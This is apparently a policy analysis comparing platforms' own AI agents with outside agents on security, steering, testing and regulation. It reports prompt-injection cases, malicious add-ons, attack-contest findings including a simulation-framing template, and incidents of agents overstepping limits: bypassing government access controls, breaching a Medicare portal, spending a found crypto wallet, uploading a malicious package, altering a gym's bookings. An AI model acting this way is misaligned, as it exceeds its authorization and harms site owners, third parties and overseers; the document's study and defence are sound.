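| Microsoft 365 Copilot (in-house) | Aim Security | Employee's email and files | 9.3 or 7.5 out of 10 | About four months |
| Gemini (in-house) | Nassi and colleagues | Email, location, camera, home devices | 73% of threats high to critical | About four months |
| Comet (outside) | Brave | Perplexity account, Gmail | "Critical", according to Beebom | First fix in two days, still incomplete after 26 |
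| OpenClaw (outside) | DepthFirst | Anything the user can do on the computer | 8.8 out of 10 | Corrected before disclosure, but users had to update |

The severity ratings come from different scales, and the repair times don't favor either group. Microsoft and Google took months but seem to have fixed more, while Perplexity quickly released a patch that didn't hold. The clearest difference is where the software runs. Microsoft changed Copilot on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. OpenClaw runs on its users' computers, so anyone who didn't update remained at risk. An outside agent that runs on its maker's servers doesn't have this disadvantage.

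OpenClaw also has a problem that a stricter owner could have reduced. Users extend the agent with add-ons from a public collection. According to the security vendor Adversa AI, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could contribute to it. Tenable, another vendor, reports that a search found a few hundred malicious add-ons. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organization, describes a demonstration in which a malicious add-on was made to look trustworthy and was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. Such an add-on can instruct the agent to misuse the access it already has, without having to break into the computer. Some kind of review is therefore as justified for add-ons as it was for apps.

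OpenAI's research agent is an in-house agent in ChatGPT but an outside agent when it reads a user's Gmail. In June 2025 researchers reported that a hidden instruction in an email could make it send the user's private messages to an attacker. OpenAI fixed this by early August. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and her employer's security software might not have detected the leak. That gives a platform a reason to be careful about agents that run elsewhere. But the platform could also filter out malicious emails before any agent reads them, which would protect users of both Gemini and ChatGPT.

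### Why counting incidents doesn't work

Incident totals are a poor way to compare the safety of in-house and outside agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total depends on how hard people look, and it doesn't show how many tasks went well.

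People also examine some agents more closely than others. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, while outsiders can't inspect most of Gemini's. Chaikin and Sahib state in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave was developing its own browsing agent when it examined Comet. This helps explain why Brave looked for flaws there, though the flaw it found was real. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further discoveries had shown that the whole industry was at risk, not just one careless company. After Brave published more flaws in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the makers had fixed them.

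Companies decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The company did not announce this because it considered the case similar to others it had already published. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

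A made-up example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an in-house agent performs a billion tasks a year and has ten known incidents, while an outside agent performs ten million and has two. The outside agent has fewer known incidents but 20 times as many per task. If researchers discover half of the outside agent's incidents but only one in fifty of the in-house agent's, the ranking reverses, because the true rates are 0.4 per million tasks for the outside agent and 0.5 for the in-house one.

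*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. With these records, an investigator could tell whether an agent placed a wrong order because of a weak model, an overly broad permission or a malicious product page.

### What the attack contests found

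Contests avoid some of these problems because the same people attack several models under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful one for this question. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated situations, such as sorting email, reviewing code and operating a booking page. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the model would read. An attack succeeded if the text made the model perform a specific harmful action and, in nearly all situations, the model's final answer also hid that action from the user.

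The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. So in this test, the models from Google and Amazon, which own some of the most important platforms, were much easier to hijack than the model from Anthropic, which mostly needs access to other companies' platforms.

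This result counts against the assumption that a platform's owner has the safer technology, but it doesn't show whose product is safer, because the contest tested models without the confirmations, filters and limits that Google or Amazon would put around them. The models are also no longer recent. When Dziemian and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro to the rerun, only 16% of the attacks succeeded against it, about a third of its predecessor's rate. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the study, which calls for some caution, although the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

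The rates are also higher than a random attacker could expect, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But a real attacker can keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models. Selected attacks from that contest made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the tested situations on a single try. After ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

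### Attack rates in 2026 system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. These results suggest considerable progress. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's system card, attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

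Zero failures is encouraging, but 129 scenarios are not many. By the rule of thumb used earlier for testing agents, that result in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%.

OpenAI's test results for its GPT-5.6 models vary with the type of attack. Its most capable version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% to 3.32% of the time against two sister models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these percentages are not the chance of a real breach. Opus 5's lower rate, 2.0% compared with 3.77%, does not establish that it is safer than Sol, because the companies used different attacks and counted attempts differently. Both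 companies have since released newer models.

A single model can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A sensible access rule would therefore depend on the combination of the model, its permissions and its surroundings.

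In the contest, whether agents were more vulnerable when they operated a screen or when they used structured tools depended on the model. Across all models, attacks succeeded less often against agents that operated a screen (3.13%) than against agents that used structured tools (4.82%), but the screen was the riskier setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. A platform that withholds its API and leaves outside agents to work through the screen may therefore raise the chance of a successful attack for some agents and not for others, though offering an API still lets the platform limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

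### Is an established developer enough?

OpenAI is one of the most established AI developers, and its disclosures in 2026 show why it would be inadequate for platforms simply to trust agents from large, experienced developers and keep out the rest.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, in which a model, without any attacker involved, ignored its instructions or did something its developer had not authorized and would not have wanted. Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI often learned of them months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something its task required. In its written reasoning, the model considered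 whether it had permission, then dismissed the question because the owner had, it reasoned, effectively abandoned the money.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the best documented case. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent had obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

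Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released by the Australian parliament to show how slowly the government learned of the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it more than a week later.

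These cases are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misbehaves for its customers. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the six cases that OpenAI published in September all came from training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and has extended its monitoring. It deserves some credit for publishing the cases, since a company that published nothing would look better.

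Still, they matter to a platform deciding which agents to admit. An agent that can't get what it needs may look for a way around the obstacle, and its developer may not notice for months. A platform should therefore keep its own records of what each agent does rather than rely on the developer to report trouble.

None of this is a reason to trust in-house agents more. Anthropic found that Claude had also caused cybersecurity incidents, in which it tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, suspects that training rewards cheating whenever the program that scores a model fails to detect it. If he is right, the same could happen at any company that trains agents this way, including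 one that owns a phone platform or an online store.

In August 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), described a smaller, everyday example of such behavior. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant's user may have been pleased with her booking, but the gym and the other customer were not. A platform has good reason to guard against this kind of harm, which tests for prompt injection don't measure. The gym could guard against it by having its server enforce the booking rules on every request, whether from a person or an agent.

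### Steering

The security tests don't measure whether an agent steers its user toward whatever profits its owner. Kapoor and colleagues predict that platform agents will do so, but they infer this from incentives, which don't show how often Rufus, Gemini or Copilot actually steers users or how much those users lose by it.

The disputes contain only hints of steering, such as the instructions hidden on WhatsApp's help pages and Doubao's ability to send shoppers to ByteDance's own store. Makers of outside agents can also have a motive to steer users if they earn commissions or sell advertising.

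An agent can also steer users without anyone intending it, for example by favoring products near the top of a list. In a shop that sells those positions, an outside agent with this tendency would favor advertisers' products even though its maker earned nothing from the advertisers. Amazon might therefore still influence a user who switched from Rufus to such an agent, because it would still control the page even if it no longer controlled the assistant.

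Researchers could measure the effect with an audit, sending the same shopping requests to Rufus and an outside agent from new accounts so that past purchases did not influence the results. They would record whether each agent chose one of Amazon's own brands or a sponsored product, and compare price, delivery time and quality with the best alternative. If the outside agent chose Amazon's brands 10% of the time and Rufus 15%, they would need about 700 requests per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For Gemini and Copilot, they could ask for a map, a calendar or a place to store files, and count how often each assistant suggested its owner's service.

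A difference alone would not prove favoritism, as with Haupt's test for rankings. In a copy of a shop, researchers could randomly swap brand names and "sponsored" labels between identical products and see whether the agent's choices changed. An outside agent that uses a browser can shop in such a copy, but Rufus works in Amazon's store, so testing it this way would need Amazon's cooperation. In-house agents are therefore harder to audit this way, and a regulator may have to order the experiment.

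The audit should also report how much the steering costs users. An assistant that chooses the owner's brand twice as often but adds five cents to each order is a much smaller problem than one that rarely favors the brand but hides a cheaper medicine.

### When many agents fail together

Having several agents protects users best when the agents fail independently. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, which provides some evidence on whether they do. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In a market of ten agents built on models like these, an attack that broke the most resistant one would, on average, also break between four and seven of the other nine.

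Weaker attacks are less likely to work on other models. None of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Having several agents therefore helps much more against ordinary attackers than against the best ones. The most versatile attack was a template that made the model treat its environment as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models from several companies.

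Real agents may fail together less often than these models did, because each maker adds its own filters and permissions. But makers can also copy one another's defenses, including the weak ones.

Failures can also spread across one company's products. In 2026, a malfunction stopped users from uploading files to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for about four hours, according to the OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026). It caused no reported harm beyond inconvenience. A similar outage would matter more if people relied on one agent to pay bills or reorder medicine and their bank or pharmacy accepted no other. A platform that allows a second agent gives its users a fallback during an outage, even if both agents are equally vulnerable to prompt injection.

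### The comparison that would settle it

To find out whether a platform's own agent is safer than outside agents, someone would have to run both on the same platform with the same tasks, permissions and attacks. This should be possible on Android from August 2027, when Google has to open its virtual window and the other functions to certified assistants.

Testers could give Gemini and several outside assistants a few hundred tasks, such as ordering groceries, answering messages and changing a booking. They would place malicious text in the apps and have skilled attackers spend equal time on each assistant, with all its normal safeguards on. Distinguishing a 1% attack success rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 independent attempts per assistant. The attempts would have to cover many different situations, because a hundred variations on one trick would mostly test the same weakness.

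As in an audit of Apple's intermediary, the testers would also have to record completed tasks and interruptions, because an assistant could avoid being hijacked by refusing every task. They would need to estimate how much damage a hijacked assistant could do. An assistant that attackers hijack twice as often as another may still be safer if it can only fill a shopping cart while the other can read every email.

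The most informative addition would be to test each outside assistant again without the new access, using whatever websites and cruder methods remain open to it. If an assistant did as well as Gemini with equal access but much worse without it, the platform's restriction would be creating a good part of the danger used to justify it.

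## Who writes the rules for agents

Even if Gemini and outside assistants were tested fairly, someone would still have to decide what score is good enough and what an agent must do besides resist attacks. So far, platforms have written most of these rules in their terms of service, but standards groups and legislators have begun to write others.

### What a rule has to settle

Suppose an agent orders groceries for a customer. The shop wants the agent to identify itself, so it can tell whether the customer placed the order by hand. The customer wants the agent to ask her before it pays, at least for large orders or new addresses. A limit on data would let the agent see her address but not five years of purchases. Both she and the shop need a way to stop the agent partway through. If it orders too much milk, a log of each step would help them find out why, and somebody has to pay for the mistake.

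The answer to the last question affects all the others. A shop that pays for agents' mistakes will demand more confirmations and fuller logs, which it may not bother with if it bears no losses. Engineers can build the other rules into software, but only a contract or a law can assign liability.

### Four possible authors

Platforms know their own systems best and can change a rule in a day, but they suffer little when a rule is too strict. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Resy has some reason to be strict, because software that books every good table hurts other diners. But an overly strict rule harms the diners who lose their accounts and the makers of their agents, while an overly loose one harms other diners, restaurants and, to some extent,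 Resy itself.

An independent certifier has no competing agent to protect. If it is too strict, it harms makers of good agents and their users, and if it is too lenient, it harms users and platforms. The certifier loses little from either mistake until its reputation suffers, so its standards depend largely on who chooses it. Agent makers who can choose among certifiers will prefer a lenient one, while a certifier that needs a platform's approval, as on Android, may be too strict. Publishing the test results would let outsiders notice either problem.

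Standards bodies are good at making products work together, but the companies that can spare engineers for meetings write most of the standards. Small developers and users rarely attend, even though standards that are too demanding hurt small developers and standards that are too weak hurt users. Large companies can usually ignore a voluntary standard they dislike.

Only legislators and agencies can assign liability and force a platform to open. Their mistakes also affect the most agents, because a bad law covers every agent in the country. Such a law may also take years to repeal. Agencies tend to err toward strictness because officials get blamed when an agent they approved empties someone's bank account, but rarely when a useful agent never reaches the market.

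### A draft law that combines them

In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill that would give each of these rule-writers a role. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) explains that people could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, bank or manage accounts for them on large platforms. The agent's maker would register with the FTC. The FTC would have 180 days to evaluate the agent and could authorize independent certifiers to speed this up. NIST, the US standards agency, would identify open protocols for access or write model standards where none exist.

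Platforms would still set privacy and security standards, but only "reasonably necessary" ones, and would have to file them publicly with the FTC. A platform that refused an agent would have to publish its reason and give the agent's maker a proposed 14 days to fix the problem. The maker could also appeal to the FTC. Platforms would find it much harder to hide a pretext under these rules than in their terms of service, because outsiders could compare the stated reason with the published standard and with how the platform treats its own agent.

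Agents would also have duties. They could not act against their user's interests or pass their authority to anyone else without her consent, and they would have to keep records she can see. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that Amazon's Alexa, too, would have to put the customer's interests before Amazon's. It adds that an agent can do this only if it can identify the customer's interests and she can tell what it is doing.

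The draft has some gaps. A developer may replace an agent's underlying model several times in 180 days, and the summary sets no deadline for deciding appeals. The draft requires a platform to give outside agents access equivalent to its own agent's, but also states that the law gives an agent no greater access than a user has. These provisions conflict whenever the platform's agent uses a private channel that users lack. The draft also leaves a working group to decide who pays for losses from fraud and honest mistakes.

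### The open protocols

Companies are meanwhile agreeing on protocols, which are shared formats for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange.

| Protocol | What it covers | Who started or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent finds and calls an app's functions | Started by Anthropic, now under the Linux Foundation |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents from different makers work together | Started by Google, now under the Linux Foundation |
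| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout through an assistant | OpenAI and the payment company Stripe |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Product search, cart, checkout and order tracking | Google and several retailers, with a council of companies |
| Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy") | How an agent signs in for a user, and with what permissions | Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents |

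MCP has the broadest backing. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, announced in December that Anthropic had given it MCP. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the new foundation's platinum members. With so many competitors involved, no single company can easily use MCP to disadvantage the others. But several of these members own large platforms, and users have no comparable position in the foundation.

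Standards for shopping and payments are more divided. OpenAI and Stripe published their protocol in September 2025, and Google announced UCP in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Card networks have their own programs, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay. Visa also works with OpenAI on payments that agents start, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). Many companies support more than one effort. Stripe and Shopify, for example, back Poppy and also take part in a rival protocol run by Visa, according to Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win and advises merchants not to wait for one.

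Poppy, the Personal Agent Protocol, is meant to give sites an option between banning agents and giving them full access. In an example on the protocol's site, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, but the agent could see a guest's reservations only after she signs in and could book only with her approval. In the early draft, a user could choose only between read-only and write access, so she could not let an agent book a room without also letting it change other things, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that version 1.0 was released in November, with signed approvals and payments tied to them planned for later. Three Shopify stores checked that month were publishing files in an older version, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't use.

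Anyone may use an open protocol such as UCP, but each company still decides whom to deal with. Amazon and Meta both joined UCP's council in April 2026, and Amazon blocked Meta's agent from its store five months later. Similarly, US merchants can offer UCP checkout on Google only once Google selects them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

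### One purchase through a protocol

*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google demonstration in which an agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop and applies a discount code that lowers the price to $31.50. Several parties can stop such a purchase before it is complete.

| Step | Who can refuse | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| The shop publishes a profile of its functions and payment methods | The shop | Any, since it need not publish one |
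| The agent's software reads the profile | The agent's maker | A function's definition is not on its claimed owner's web address |
| The agent sends a request with a link to its own profile | The shop | The agent's profile is unreachable or badly formed |
| The shop compares the two profiles | The shop | They have no functions in common |
| The shop opens a checkout and calculates the price | The shop | For example, the bouquet is sold out |
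| The agent asks the customer to confirm, if its rules require that | The customer | Any |
| A payment company processes the card | The payment company or bank | For example, suspected fraud |

The protocol's error codes for a shop's refusals cover technical failures but not security objections. A shop that distrusts an agent can still reject its requests, as any website can, without telling the agent's maker why. Adding a standard code for security refusals, with a link to the rule the agent broke, would take little work and make it easier to detect when security is a pretext.

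The shop remains the "merchant of record", the legal seller, which normally handles refunds and disputed payments. If the agent orders the wrong flowers, the shop may lose money over a mistake by software it neither made nor chose. That gives it a fair reason to be selective about which agents it accepts, even if it has no agent of its own.

### Signed identity and its gatekeepers

A link to a profile is easy to copy, so an agent also needs a way to prove that the profile is its own. Web Bot Auth does this with cryptographic signatures. The agent's maker keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. According to Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, the agent signs each request, and its signature covers the site's name and an expiry time. The site checks the signature against the public key. A thief who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after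 it expires.

Web Bot Auth is now a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish keys for their crawlers, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. Perplexity's shopping assistant might still not sign its requests.

The main dispute is over who keeps the list of trusted signers. Cloudflare introduced a "signed agents" category in August 2025. *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT's agent and Block's Goose among the first outside members, along with Cloudflare's own remote browser. The blogger positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, objected that an allowlist run by one company is a vendor approval system rather than an internet protocol. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the signatures sound but complains that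 Cloudflare becomes both the judge of agents and their gateway.

Cloudflare has since proposed a format for lists that anyone can write and any site can import, which it hopes will create competing curators. This would weaken the complaint if sites used the other lists, but a busy site owner will probably keep whatever list comes with the service. Crawlbase, which has an interest because it sells web scraping, adds that a signature shows who is making a request but not whether they have permission to access the site.

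Signatures also work better for agents that run on a company's servers, where the company can protect the private key. An agent that runs on the user's computer, as Comet does, would have to store the key where others could extract it or have a server sign each request. The appeals court's ruling in Amazon's case gave makers a legal reason to run agents on users' computers, but the identity standard may give them a technical reason to run agents on their own servers.

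### NIST's work on agents

NIST writes standards and guidance but doesn't license agents. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to help industry develop agent standards, support open-source protocols and research agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The aims in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* include agents that work securely for their users and "cementing U.S. dominance". The second is an industrial goal that could make NIST reluctant to endorse requirements that American companies dislike.

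A related project would show how businesses can apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work isn't binding but often influences regulators and government purchasing. NIST staff have also published a series on agent identity. By October it included *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which gives principles for designing these systems.

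In the same month, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without authorization. They cover monitoring, keeping evidence, shutting an agent down, and notifying affected parties and the government. They are mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents, so they fit OpenAI's Medicare breach better than a shopping agent's mistake. But they may also apply to companies that deploy agents, and a shop could reasonably ask an agent's maker to follow the ones on logging, shutdown and notification.

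The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, told NIST that unclear law already discourages security work. A company that monitors an agent for attacks has to collect data about what the agent does, and may not know how much data privacy law allows it to collect. The group prefers technical standards to mandates. Standards could well clarify what to monitor, but a platform could still refuse an agent that meets them.

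### A right to use one's own agent

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argue for such a duty in their essay "Why Can't Your AI Agent Book a Flight?". *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, a reply by Rinehart (2026) published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out their conditions. People would have a right to use an agent that works through their own browser and login, acts only at their direction, identifies itself, collects no more data than the transaction needs, and meets reasonable security requirements. Fradkin and Imas reason that someone who may hire a human personal shopper should be able to use an AI one.

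The condition about identity addresses Amazon's strongest complaint against Perplexity. The other conditions are harder to apply. A prompt injection can make an honest agent act against its user's instructions, so the law would have to require precautions instead of perfect obedience. A shop can't see what an agent's maker does with a screenshot. Requiring agents to run in the user's own browser would exclude those that run in a remote browser, even where that is safer.

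Rinehart objects that a right of access would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems before standards exist. This objection applies to a duty to build new interfaces, but much less to a duty to admit Fradkin and Imas's agent, which uses the same pages as a person does.

He also argues that shops built their systems for slow human customers. A person might check a ticket price ten times a day, while an agent that checks every ten seconds does so 8,640 times. Shops can solve most of this problem by limiting requests per customer, and Warner's draft would let platforms charge for traffic above a reasonable threshold. A per-customer limit doesn't help when 10,000 agents each make one request the moment tickets go on sale. The seller could hold a lottery instead, which would treat people with and without agents alike.

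Rinehart's most serious objection is that the risks are largely untested, so "reasonable security requirements" has no settled meaning. He cites researchers who recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses. The attack tests support his caution, but the same caution would justify delaying the platforms' own agents, which already make purchases. It is a better argument for opening platforms gradually than for giving them a general veto over outside agents. A law could first let outside agents track orders and fill carts, then add payments once the agents had passed tests. If platforms block outside agents until the risks are understood, researchers will learn about those risks more slowly.

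Rinehart would rather let companies experiment with several protocols than have the government choose one. He expected the market to produce some, and the new protocols of 2026 support that. But Amazon's block on Meta's agent shows why a common format may not be enough.

### Agents that represent the user

A right to choose an agent is of limited use if every available agent serves its maker. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds no requirement for companies to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* adds that people tend to assume software on their own device works for them.

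Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. They want governments to fund capable open models and computing power so that advocates don't have to depend on the companies whose platforms they threaten. Regulators could ban platforms from blocking agents that use the ordinary user interface, and perhaps require platforms to open their APIs to authorized agents.

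The plan also requires new institutions. Credentials would show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. Digital clearinghouses would mediate transactions between agents, monitor them for fraud and prompt injection, and provide a remedy when something goes wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal, and that a company may start with an advocate and later turn it into a platform agent. Open models help users check and replace an agent, but they don't make it secure. The open model Qwen3 VL, for example, did poorly in the attack contest. A legal duty of loyalty, like the one in Warner's draft, would address the maker's motives more directly, but enforcing it would require steering audits of a kind nobody has yet published.

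Clearinghouses could also become new gatekeepers. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this, because a platform gets its power from bundling many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. But Cloudflare already protects websites, keeps a list of trusted agents and offers a browser for agents, which suggests that clearinghouses may not stay limited to one function unless a rule requires it.

### Whether a dominant platform's rules spread

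A developer who must satisfy one very large platform may find it cheapest to build a single agent that follows that platform's rules everywhere. Lawyers already give similar advice. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* tells developers to test their agents against attacks and document their design choices, and warns that platforms may not admit an agent whose maker can't demonstrate enough safeguards. This shows what lawyers recommend, but it is only indirect evidence of what developers build.

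Rules spread faster when they are defaults. Every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically, though few of the owners will have studied the protocol. On every site it visits, Meta's Muse looks for that file first. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, so that "the default effectively becomes the standard". He warns that whoever sets the defaults can charge for access later, and that the protocol does not by itself settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes.

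However, Perplexity refused to follow Amazon's rule on identification, and the competing payment protocols show that no company can yet impose its own. A platform's rules are most likely to be widely adopted where developers can't avoid the platform, as with Google's conditions for assistants on Android.

A platform's rule for outside agents may improve safety far beyond that platform. Shopify requires agents that buy for people to include a human review step, and a developer who adds one for Shopify's stores may keep it for all other stores. But Rinehart reports that Shopify also directs these developers to its own checkout technology, from which it can earn fees. The review step protects buyers whichever checkout they use, so a regulator or standards body could make it a general rule without also requiring Shopify's checkout.
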